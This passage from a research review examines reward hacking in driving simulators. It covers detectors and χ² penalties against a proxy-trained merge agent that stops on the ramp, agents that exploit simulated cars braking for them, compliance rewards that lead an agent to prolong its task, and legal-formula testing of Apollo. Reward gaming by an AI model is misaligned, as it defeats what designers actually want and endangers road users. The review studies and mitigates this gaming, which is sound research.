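One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both detectors use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

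| Task and error | Problematic policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, velocity for commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The bottleneck is a second road layout, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. A third detector, which averaged a different distance measure, matched the first in three rows but did slightly worse on the velocity proxy, at 52.7 per cent.

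The detector that worked best on the other three tasks was therefore little better than chance at finding the stopped car. The range detector did better on that task but was close to chance on the scope error. A designer would have to know which mistake the reward contained before choosing a detector. The samples are also small. With seven problematic and three acceptable policies, the 81 per cent in the first row means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

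These detectors also measure how differently a policy drives, not whether it does harm. A policy that merges more skilfully than a four-unit network could therefore get a high score because it drives differently from that network.

### A definition based on ordinary driving

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same merge task to define reward hacking. An agent trained to maximise commute times would also do badly on the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking, because longer commutes are not a reasonable proxy for the goal of shorter ones. The definition also needs a threshold for poor performance, since an agent can fall short of the best possible result without exploiting anything.

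They take both from a reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A proxy P is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward T in the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy:

E[ (P − mean of P)/σ_P × (T − mean of T)/σ_T ] = r, with r > 0

E is the average over what the reference policy does, and σ is the standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. The stopped car creates traffic situations that rarely occur in ordinary driving, and in those situations the correlation no longer holds.

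Pan and colleagues had measured a negative correlation for this proxy, the only negative one among the four environments they tested. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues compared total rewards over 30 drives by agents that were learning or had learned the task, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared rewards in individual situations under the reference policy. Whether a proxy looks reasonable therefore depends on whose driving the designers consider when they choose it.

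### A penalty for unusual situations

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to train on the proxy while penalising the agent for straying from what the reference policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues have the agent maximise

J(P) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P √(1 − r²)

J(P) is the agent's average proxy reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's driving departs from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the agent's own driving, of a ratio minus 1. The ratio is the share of time the agent spends in a given combination of situation and action, divided by the share the reference policy spends in it.

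Suppose the reference driver spends 0.1 per cent of its time stopped on the ramp. An agent that spends 0.2 per cent of its time stopped there has a χ² of about 0.001, while one that spends half its time stopped there has a χ² of about 249, because its share is 500 times the reference driver's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is more commonly used for this purpose, would be only 2.8 for the second agent. Because χ² grows so steeply, it is very effective at discouraging behaviour that is rare in ordinary driving.

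The weight λ (lambda) falls as the correlation r rises, since a better proxy needs less correction. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations − √((1 − r²)χ²))

With a correlation of 0.6, this formula guarantees an improvement only if the agent that stops half the time raises the proxy reward by more than 12.6 standard deviations. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that does something the reference policy never does.

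Nobody can list every traffic situation, so a second neural network, the discriminator, estimates χ² by learning to tell the agent's driving from the reference policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best weight for each penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57,380 |
| Reference policy | −2,280 |
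| Trained on the proxy, penalty for unusual actions | −1,290 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1,150 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

Without a penalty, the agent did about 25 times as badly as the reference policy. With the best penalty, it achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, even though it had no access to that reward.

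The advantage over the simpler penalty was small in traffic but much larger in a simulation of insulin dosing, where small differences in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. The simpler penalty compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation. Pan and colleagues' detectors also compare actions this way, so they may miss a policy that differs only slightly at each step.

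The results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. At a weight of 0.00001, the agent still hacked the reward and scored −54,350. At 0.00002, the median run scored −1,350, but the results varied so widely that some runs must still have failed. At 0.00004, the reward hacking stopped. That weight is a fifth of σ_P, a value the formula would produce only if the proxy and true rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. Designers who did not know the true reward could neither calculate this correlation nor pick the best weight by comparing true rewards.

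### Preparing for the worst reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) address uncertainty about the true reward. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever is worst for it. An agent that stops on the ramp would do badly by this standard, since many of the possible rewards penalise stopping heavily.

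The inner problem, finding the worst reward for a given policy, has an exact solution. Substituting it gives an objective much like that of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ², but with a different weight and a correction to the penalty. Liu and colleagues also found that the discriminator in the earlier method had been trained too little, so the agent still entered some situations that the reference policy never did. For comparison, they retrained that agent with a better discriminator.

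A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For traffic, these were velocity, acceleration and the headway between cars. This assumption excludes bizarre rewards that no designer would want. The table compares the methods in the merge task. Its true rewards are on a different scale from those in the previous table, and its worst-case figures are in standard deviations above or below the reference policy.

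| Policy | True reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 |
| Earlier method | −666 | −19,600 |
| Earlier method, better discriminator | −799 | −13,500 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 |
| Worst-case training, known features | −675 | −11,900 |

Worst-case training reduced the potential damage by a factor of about 70 compared with the earlier method, but the true reward was somewhat lower. The worst case of −268 is still far below the reference policy. The agent's actual true reward was higher than the reference policy's, but the mathematics didn't guarantee this.

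The version with known features achieved a slightly positive worst case, 0.20, when the only possible rewards were weighted sums of velocity, acceleration and headway. But the true reward included commute time instead of velocity. When the worst case was recalculated with commute time among the features, it fell to −0.12, and the most damaging reward put most of its weight on commute time. The method therefore protects less well against a missing feature, which is what caused the car to stop, than against wrong weights.

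The designers also have to choose the correlation they assume. Liu and colleagues trained agents with different values and picked 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case reward, which can be determined without knowing the true reward. Of the eight values from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced an agent with a higher true reward than the reference policy. When the researchers converted the same eight values into weights for the earlier method, six produced agents that beat the reference policy. The newer method is more robust to changes in the reward but, in this task, was more sensitive to its own setting.

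### From the ramp to a real road

Three groups trained agents in the same merge environment, and their experiments show convincingly that a measure that tracks good traffic under ordinary driving can stop doing so once an agent optimises it. The experiments don't show how often this happens elsewhere. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine flawed proxies across four environments, and five of them lowered the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, which is reasonable when testing a remedy but makes the failure more common than it might otherwise be. Neither set of proxies is a sample of the rewards that engineers write when trying to get them right.

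The researchers could measure the damage only because they had written the true reward themselves. Engineers who could write down everything they wanted from a car would train on that. Commute time is also only a proxy for what they want, since an agent could shorten commutes by following other cars too closely, and the true reward in these experiments would not necessarily penalise that. Scoring well on the true reward therefore shows that an agent keeps traffic moving, but does not show that it drives safely.

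The remedies also depend on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model, so "ordinary driving" means driving by a formula. If designers used recordings of people instead, the penalty would allow common offences such as speeding, as limits inferred from such recordings do. It would also penalise an agent for being much more careful than the recorded drivers.

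## How SUMO's drivers compare with recorded traffic

An agent trained in SUMO learns among cars that drive by a formula, so what it learns depends partly on how closely that formula matches human driving. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared SUMO's drivers with recorded traffic and with simulators that learn to drive from recordings. The learned simulators' cars moved more like the recorded ones, but SUMO's cars left the road less often in long runs and obeyed rules that people commonly break.

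### Turning a recorded scene into a SUMO network

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second scenes that Waymo's automated cars recorded on public roads. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark based on this dataset, gives a simulator the first second of a scene and requires it to simulate the next eight. The simulator produces 32 continuations of each scene, because traffic could plausibly have continued in many ways.

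Liang wrote a program, Waymo2SUMO, to convert the scenes. Waymo's maps represent each lane as a line down its centre, while SUMO needs roads that meet at junctions, each road made of parallel lanes of similar length. The program cuts each line wherever a neighbouring lane begins or ends, then groups the matching pieces into roads. It creates a junction where lines fan out from one point or converge on one. Finally, it copies speed limits, lane widths, stop signs and traffic lights into the new network.

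The traffic-light data has gaps and errors because the recording car detects only the lights that face its own approach and sometimes misreads those. Waymo2SUMO repairs the data using standard signal sequences and the behaviour of the recorded cars. In one scene, the data showed a red light for left-turning cars that were already moving, so the program corrected the light. Such corrections are probably right in most cases, but they assume that drivers obey the lights. If a driver ran a red light, the program might turn the light green and erase the violation. The converted scenes therefore can't show how often people run red lights.

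The cars follow SUMO's default Krauss model, with the sublane model switched on. Waymo2SUMO chooses each car's route from the map, favouring main roads, and draws settings such as reaction time at random. Each car's desired speed depends on how fast the recorded car was travelling relative to the limit, so a car that was speeding in the first second will usually have a desired speed above the limit.

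Waymo2SUMO controls some of the resulting movement itself. It keeps parked cars still, and it makes some vehicles that don't fit on the road network continue at their last recorded speed and rate of turn. It also holds back cars that have stopped slightly past the line at a red light, because SUMO would otherwise drive them into the junction.

### The realism score

The benchmark uses the 32 simulated versions to estimate how probable the recorded movements would be. The 2024 edition, which Liang used, has nine measures in three groups. The kinematic group covers speed and acceleration, along the path and in turning. The interactive group covers collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to a collision. The map group covers leaving the road and the distance to its edge. A weighted average of all nine gives a realism score between 0 and 1.

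The last column of the table gives the average distance from the recorded path, in metres, for the closest of the 32 versions.

| Simulator | Realism | Kinematic | Interactive | Map | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 | 1.5 |
| BehaviorGPT | 0.747 | 0.433 | 0.800 | 0.859 | 1.4 |
| GUMP | 0.743 | 0.478 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 1.6 |
| MVTE | 0.730 | 0.450 | 0.771 | 0.838 | 1.7 |
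| VBD | 0.720 | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 1.5 |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 1.9 |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 5.8 |

Liang points out that SUMO reached 87 per cent of the best score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while SMART has about 8 million. This percentage overstates how well SUMO did, because even a very crude simulator scores well above zero. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.399 for a model in which every agent keeps a constant velocity. Its table comes from a later edition of the challenge but lists the same score for TrafficBots as Liang's does, so the two scales seem comparable. SUMO's gain over that baseline is about 72 per cent of SMART's.

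SUMO's large distance from the recorded paths does not necessarily mean that its cars drive unrealistically, because Waymo2SUMO has to estimate their routes. A simulated car that goes straight will soon be far from a recorded car that turned, even if it drives normally.

Liang also extended the simulations to 60 seconds, which gives small errors time to build up:

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
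|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long periods than the learned simulators. That is clearly true of TrafficBots, but SMART had slightly fewer collisions than SUMO. SUMO's low off-road rate is also partly due to its design, because its ordinary cars follow lanes.

The learned simulators broke right-of-way rules that SUMO enforces. In one SMART scene, left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and several collided. In a TrafficBots scene, a car from a side road ignored its stop sign and turned at the same time as a car from the main road.

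### A full stop at an empty junction

One of Liang's scenes shows an all-way stop, where every driver must stop completely before entering. An eastbound SUMO car stops and then turns right. Later a southbound car also stops, although no other vehicle is entering the junction. Liang attributes this strict compliance to the stop rule that Waymo2SUMO copied from the map.

Real drivers are much less strict about stop signs than SUMO's. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022) classified 3,004 encounters with stop signs. Drivers came to a full stop in 38 per cent of them, slowed without stopping in 50 per cent, and made no stop in 12 per cent. The study concerned type 1 diabetes and took place in Iowa and Nebraska, so its drivers are not a representative sample. It also counted a stop as full only if the car stood still for at least two seconds.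 But even if the usual rate of rolling stops were only half as high, they would still be common.

Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described rolling stops as normal, and one used the company's driving software less after it began making full stops. An agent trained among SUMO's default drivers would not learn that the car ahead may make a rolling stop, or that the driver behind may expect the agent to make one.

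Real drivers depart less from the rule on following distance. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from the same Waymo dataset and found that just over half of drivers strictly kept a safe distance, while most of the others fell only slightly short. Some of the worst apparent violations were data errors, such as overlapping vehicle detections. SUMO's Krauss drivers, by contrast, keep a safe distance by design.

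SUMO's traffic can be less realistic if its drivers stop at an empty junction where the recorded drivers rolled through. Measures of distance from a recorded path have a similar bias. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a rolling stop can score better on these measures than a correct stop made slightly late.

The 2024 realism score didn't include traffic signals. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the 2025 edition added a measure of red-light running, with a weight of only 5 per cent. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) warns of a similar problem with conventional benchmarks for driving software, on which a program can score almost perfectly while systematically violating traffic rules.

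### Agents that rely on other cars to brake

An agent can learn to drive dangerously if the simulated cars around it reliably brake for it. Suppose an agent pulls out 30 metres in front of a SUMO car travelling at 10 metres per second. With a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 21 metres to stop, so the agent gets across safely and earns its reward. A distracted person who took 2.5 seconds to react would need 36 metres and would hit the agent.

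In *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) made every other SUMO car ignore the ego vehicle, so that the agent would cross junctions through its own decisions instead of exploiting other cars' tendency to brake for it. They also penalised near-collisions, such as crossing another vehicle's path with less than 10 metres to spare.

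This closes the loophole but makes the traffic less realistic in another way, because most human drivers do brake for a car in front of them. An agent trained among drivers who never do can't learn when it is reasonable to accept another driver's offer to go first.

Researchers can also keep simulated drivers that brake for the agent and measure how much braking it causes. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross junctions without traffic lights. An agent gained 1 point for crossing and lost 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step, with no penalty for making other drivers brake. The researchers compared the agents with a rule-based program that waits until the predicted time to a collision is long enough.

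On right turns, an agent that controlled its speed throughout made other cars brake for 0.88 seconds on average, compared with 0.31 for the rule-based program. On left turns, the agent caused less braking than the program (0.38 seconds compared with 0.52). Isele and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the trained agents were more aggressive overall.

In a later test, the other cars could not slow down. An agent that only chose when to go crashed in 28 to 37 per cent of runs, up from less than 1 per cent in the earlier runs. But the researchers had also hidden some of the traffic behind obstacles and doubled its density, so the other cars' inability to slow down may explain only part of the increase. An agent that could creep forward for a better view crashed in 4 to 7 per cent of runs.

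*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) went further and penalised the agent when other cars braked. The agent gained 1 point for crossing and lost 0.1 for each 0.2-second step in which another car braked. In the example above, a car takes 2.2 seconds, or 11 steps, to brake to a halt. The agent would lose 1.1 points, more than it gained by crossing, so it would do better to wait for a larger gap.

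This agent caused less braking than one trained to keep as far as possible from other cars, but it could pull out very close behind the car ahead. Pulling out there disrupts the driver behind least, but leaves little room if the car ahead brakes. Disruption to others is therefore only a proxy for safe driving, because an agent can reduce it by taking a different risk.

### Training in varied traffic

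An agent can also learn to rely on all the other cars behaving alike. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) gave each background car in SUMO its own random characteristics, including its maximum speed, acceleration, braking and following gap, and, on a motorway, how readily it changed lanes.

They trained one merging agent in this traffic, one in ordinary SUMO traffic and one in LimSim, a simulator whose cars plan their paths in more detail. They then tested each agent in all three kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of 1,000 test runs that had no collision.

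| Tested in | Trained in ordinary SUMO | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SUMO | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Randomised SUMO | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

The agent trained in ordinary traffic did very well there, but it crashed in 44 per cent of runs when Lin and colleagues varied the other drivers. Variation in maximum speed mattered most. When they randomised everything else during training but gave all the cars the same maximum speed, the success rate in fully randomised traffic was only 65 per cent.

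Randomisation also helped in denser traffic. On a two-lane motorway in LimSim, raising the rate at which cars entered from 0.14 to 0.20 per second cut the success rate of the agent trained in ordinary SUMO traffic from 98.9 to 66.5 per cent, while the agent trained in randomised traffic stayed at 99.9 per cent.

These results are a strong reason to vary the background traffic, although randomisation slightly reduced the merging agent's success in ordinary SUMO traffic. They don't show how the agents would cope with human drivers, because LimSim is also a simulator and Lin and colleagues left tests on a real vehicle to future work. The randomised drivers also differed only in how briskly and closely they drove. Researchers could vary compliance with traffic rules too, for instance by having some cars ignore right of way, but they would need data on human violations to choose realistic rates.

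### What SUMO leaves out

Randomising SUMO's settings can't add anything that the simulator doesn't represent. Several omissions put particular norms out of reach:

- SUMO has no realistic sensors, according to a comparison of simulators by Cai, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*. A program connected through TraCI reads exact positions, even of cars that a driver couldn't see. SUMO alone therefore can't test the rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see. Isele and colleagues and Kurzer and colleagues had to model hidden areas themselves.
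- SUMO moves vehicles with basic kinematics, as *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections* (2017) describes it, without simulating how tyres grip the road. An experiment can't test whether an agent has learned to slow down on ice because its car would otherwise skid.
- Sideways movement remains limited even with the sublane model. Liang lists swerving, three-point turns and reversing among the manoeuvres that SUMO can't reproduce. This excludes the duty to give way when backing out of a parking space.
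- Drivers communicate informally, for example by inching forward in a queue to show that they want to go, which Liang also found hard to simulate. Without gestures, researchers can't test whether an agent obeys a police officer who waves it through a red light.
- SUMO lacks the unregulated crowds that Cai and colleagues wanted to simulate, in which people cut in, turn illegally or cross wherever they like. Its pedestrians keep to pavements and crossings, so an agent can't show that it gives way to someone who steps into the road elsewhere.

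A three-dimensional simulator such as CARLA can supply some of what SUMO lacks. It calculates how the car moves physically and generates camera images and lidar readings, so the agent has to detect a red light before it can obey it. CARLA's own traffic is fairly sparse and follows simple rules, so Cai and colleagues built SUMMIT on top of CARLA, used SUMO to convert real street maps, and added their own model of crowds. Their test scenes include the Magic Roundabout in Swindon and a chaotic junction at Meskel Square in Addis Ababa.

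Rezaee and colleagues connected SUMO to Webots, another three-dimensional simulator, which handled the physics of the agent's car while SUMO controlled the surrounding traffic. Their lane-changing agent, trained in SUMO alone, worked in Webots without retraining. They show it following a slower car and getting past one that partly blocked its lane, but they give no collision rate for Webots. Such a pairing makes the agent's car more realistic but doesn't change the other drivers, so an agent that exploits polite traffic in SUMO could continue to do so.

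SUMO is better suited to questions that depend little on these details. It can show how a rule affects traffic flow through a network, or how the decisions of hundreds of cars combine. It also suits discrete choices, such as whether to wait or go. In one of Liang's scenes, a light turns yellow as a car approaches, and the car drives through in two runs and stops in a third. Researchers can repeat such a choice thousands of times, change one setting and see the effect. SUMO is also fast. Lin and colleagues needed about an hour to train a merging agent in SUMO, compared with 3.5 hours in LimSim.

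### Simulators that learn from recordings

Learned simulators learn driving behavior from recorded traffic. SMART, for example, divides driving into short movements and predicts the next one for each road user, much as a language model predicts the next word. If the recorded drivers rolled through stop signs, the simulated cars can do so too, even if no one programmed them to.

Simulated cars can also learn errors from recorded traffic. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these errors to what the recording car couldn't see. If a driver brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording car, the car in the data appears to stop for no reason. A simulator trained on such scenes may produce cars that stop at random. In tests on Waymo scenes, SMART had a collision rate of 5.5 per cent and a traffic violation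 rate of 3.9 per cent. CAT-K, a simulator trained further to correct its own errors, still had rates of 4.7 and 3.5 per cent.

An agent trained among these cars would encounter more human habits than it would in SUMO, but it couldn't tell a habit from a fault in the simulator.

A high realism score doesn't rule out such faults. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their own agents, which learned from self-play and a small amount of human data, with a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving. SMART had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often and completed fewer trips. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism measure as a reward for further training, which creates a risk of reward hacking.

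Wang and colleagues correct the faults with a second network that rates each possible movement between 0 and 1. The simulator multiplies the movement's original probability by exp(βR), where R is the rating and β sets the strength of the correction, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If β were 2, the probability of a movement rated 1 would increase about 7.4-fold relative to that of a movement rated 0. Wang and colleagues report that the correction reduced collisions by 31 per cent and traffic violations by 33 per cent. The second network learned to rate movements from simulated scenes that a program had labelled using explicit criteria for safety, physical feasibility and compliance with traffic rules. The researchers therefore had to specify some of the norms themselves, even though the simulator learned to drive from people.

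## Checking driving software against written traffic law

Researchers can test driving software against written traffic law instead of inferring rules from how people drive. They translate a law into a formula, run the software in a simulator, and use a program to check whether the recorded drive satisfies the formula. Most of this work tests Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in CARLA or in LGSVL, another detailed driving simulator.

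### A red-light law as a formula

Article 38 of the regulations that implement China's road safety law forbids vehicles to pass a red light, with one exception: "vehicles turning right can pass without hindering the passage of vehicles or pedestrians". Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, translated this article into signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold at each moment of a recording. The operator G means "always", and F[0,3] means "at some point between now and three time steps from now". Slightly shortened, their two red-light formulas are:

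`G( (red & at_junction & not turning_right) -> F[0,3](speed < 0.5) )`

`G( (red & at_junction & turning_right & not priority_vehicle_ahead & not priority_pedestrian_ahead) -> F[0,2](speed > 0.5) )`

The first formula covers cars going straight or turning left. Whenever such a car is at a red light, its speed must drop below 0.5 kilometres per hour within three time steps. The G operator repeats this check at every moment, so a car that stops and then pulls away with the line still ahead of it breaks the rule. By contrast, the red-light rule that SYMPLEX learned from expert drives checked only one move at a time.

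The second formula, which covers right turns, departs from the statute in two ways. The law permits a right turn on red, but the formula requires one, so a driver who waits for green breaks the formula. The law also forbids a turning driver to hinder a pedestrian, but the formula applies only when no pedestrian with priority is ahead, so a car that turns into a pedestrian's path breaks neither formula. The same language could express the duty to yield. For example, Sun and colleagues' formula for junctions without traffic lights keeps the car below 0.5 kilometres per hour until no vehicle with priority is ahead.

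A checker also needs numbers where the law has words:

| Idea in the law | What the formulas test |
|---|---|
| Passing | Speed above 0.5 kilometres per hour |
| Being at the junction | Stop line or junction at most 2 units of distance ahead |
| A pedestrian to whom the car must yield | A pedestrian with priority, such as one on a crossing, within 5 metres ahead |
| A safe distance in which to stop for yellow | Stop line up to 3.5 units ahead |

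Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the law leaves such details to common sense, and they let users change the values. If the units are metres, the fixed value of 3.5 in the last row is too short, because a car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour and braking at 4.5 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop. A better definition would depend on speed, as the safe gap in SUMO's car-following model does.

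### The distance from a violation

To guide its search for violations, LawBreaker scores each drive by how close it came to one. The score is negative if the car kept the law and zero or higher if it broke it. With a speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour, a car that peaks at 85 scores 5, and one that peaks at 70 scores −10.

The checker scores a longer formula by combining the scores of its parts. It takes the lower score if a violation requires two conditions at once, and the higher if either condition is enough. It takes the highest score over the period for something that must happen at some point, and the lowest for something that must hold throughout.

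A car violates the first red-light formula if it is at a red light and its speed is at least 0.5 kilometres per hour in the current step and each of the next three. The score is the lowest of those four speeds minus 0.5. For example, a car at a red light with speeds of 20, 14, 8 and 3 scores 2.5, which is a violation, while a car that slows from 20 to 12, 5 and 0 scores −0.5 and complies with the law.

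The score does not measure danger. A car that creeps straight across the line on red at 1 kilometre per hour scores 0.5. So does a car that waits at the same light before turning right with nobody in the way, because it is half a kilometre per hour below the speed the second formula requires.

### How LawBreaker searches

A driver can usually break a law in several ways. On yellow, for instance, Apollo can fail to stop when it has room, or hesitate at the line when it should drive on. LawBreaker splits each formula into the different ways of violating it and looks for a scene that produces each one. The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change:

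1. It generates 20 random scenes, each with its own weather, time of day, pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles.
2. It runs Apollo in each scene and scores the drive against every violation not yet found.
3. When a drive commits one of these violations, it saves the scene and crosses the violation off the list. For each of the others, it keeps the scene that came closest.
4. It creates 20 new scenes by mixing and altering the best ones, for example by moving a car's starting point or changing its speed, and returns to step 2.

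After 20 rounds of new scenes, the search has tried 420 in total. In one scene, Apollo might reach the stop line just before the light turns yellow and legally drive on. Starting it a few metres further back may make it hesitate and cross on red.

Sun and colleagues identified 60 provisions that constrain an automated car. They could express 57 as formulas, but not, for example, a duty to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. They could test none of the 12 motorway provisions.

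Apollo broke 14 of the 24 provisions, including all three parts of Article 38. Version 6.0 broke all 14 and version 5.0 broke 12. In 173 scenes the violation came with a crash, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to deep learning, which they say made the newer version drive more aggressively. They gave Apollo the true positions of nearby objects, so failures to detect a car or pedestrian cannot explain these results. They repeated each case at least three times but could not rule out that delays between Apollo and the simulator caused some violations.

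Some of the 14 violations were overly cautious. Apollo sometimes stood still at a green light, which breaks the formula because the formula treats permission to go on green as a duty. Others were dangerous, such as rushing a yellow light or driving fast in heavy rain or fog.

Using the scores to guide the search helped only a little. Of 82 possible violations, the guided search found about 23 per run on average, while randomly generated scenes exposed 20. Apollo's violations were evidently easy enough to find that 420 random scenes exposed most of the ones the guided search found.

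### Faster and broader searches

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ROMAN*, replaced the genetic algorithm with a neural network of the kind used in language models. They trained it on 12,800 scenes from LawBreaker to compose scenes likely to cause serious violations. A language model rated each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for frequency, and the product of the two ratings, divided by 4, determined the violation's weight.

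ROMAN found that Apollo 8.0 violated each of the 81 formulas tested in CARLA. Several formulas can come from a single article of traffic law, so they are not 81 separate laws. At junctions of two-way roads, ROMAN caused an average of 6.41 violations per scene, compared with 5.94 for ABLE (another search tool) and 4.11 for LawBreaker. These counts overstate the number of separate mistakes, because a car that hesitates on yellow and then crosses on red breaks two formulas with one error.

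Two of the articles that Apollo broke in ROMAN's scenes, on yielding at unmarked junctions and on not entering a congested one, were ones for which LawBreaker had found no violation. Both the Apollo version and the simulator had changed, so the older software may have obeyed them. But when Chi and colleagues ran LawBreaker on the newer version, it again missed violations that ROMAN found for both articles, so a search that finds no violation is weak evidence that the software obeys the law.

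*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SLaFE, a tool that uses a language model to translate the law. SLaFE treats a violation as entering a forbidden area under certain conditions, such as the space beyond the stop line while the light is red. To measure how close the car is to a violation, it calculates what share of the area the car could currently reach is forbidden. If the car could reach 200 square metres and 50 of them lie beyond the line, the score is 0.25. SLaFE then adds vehicles that block the legal ways forward, and it reuses promising scenes for similar laws.

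In tests of Apollo 7.0 on ten Chinese and American rules, SLaFE found violations of all ten. Among the other tools, VioHawk found nine, ABLE three and LawBreaker two. SLaFE found its first red-light violation in 3 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 33 minutes 53 seconds for LawBreaker. This comparison favors SLaFE, because it works on all the laws together and Liu and colleagues count the time for each law only from the previous success. The total times are a fairer comparison, at about 51 minutes for SLaFE's ten laws and 81 minutes for VioHawk's nine.

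Their version of the Chinese red-light rule only prohibits vehicles from crossing the intersection on red. It omits the exception for right turns, which LawBreaker had changed from a permission into a requirement.

EVITA, the tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found clearly more red-light and speeding violations in Apollo than the earlier tool DoppelTest, and slightly more stop-sign violations.

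Other researchers use the formulas to correct the car's driving. In *REDriver*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) check the path Apollo plans and adjust it when a violation is likely. They report that this greatly improves compliance with Chinese traffic law and adds little computation. *FixDrive* (2025) repairs driving behaviour using LawBreaker's language and its formulas for the traffic laws of China and Singapore.

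Writing formulas by hand takes a lot of work, and someone has to revise them whenever the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model work out which of 310 Chinese provisions apply in a given situation and what they require. They scored how closely the wording of its answers matched requirements that people had derived, with 1 being a perfect match. The model scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best of the other methods. A person would still have a good deal to correct.

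Jian and colleagues also monitored 20 automated vehicles from research institutions on real roads with virtual traffic. Of these, 85 per cent crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield to someone with priority, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. Experts confirmed the violations. The researchers designed the 15 test situations to provoke violations, so these rates don't show how often automated cars break the law on public roads.

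### Penalising violations during training

The same kind of formula can shape what an agent learns. A restraining bolt attaches a reward to a temporal-logic formula and adds it to the agent's ordinary reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed in 2024 that rewarding compliance can lead an agent to prolong its task. Suppose a car earns 50 points for arriving and 1 point for every step in which it obeys the red-light rule, including steps when it is nowhere near a traffic light. Driving straight to the destination in 20 steps earns 70 points, while circling the block and arriving after 100 steps earns 150.

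A normative restraining bolt penalises violations instead, so circling the block earns nothing extra. The new reward in each step is

R′ = R − Σ rᵢ

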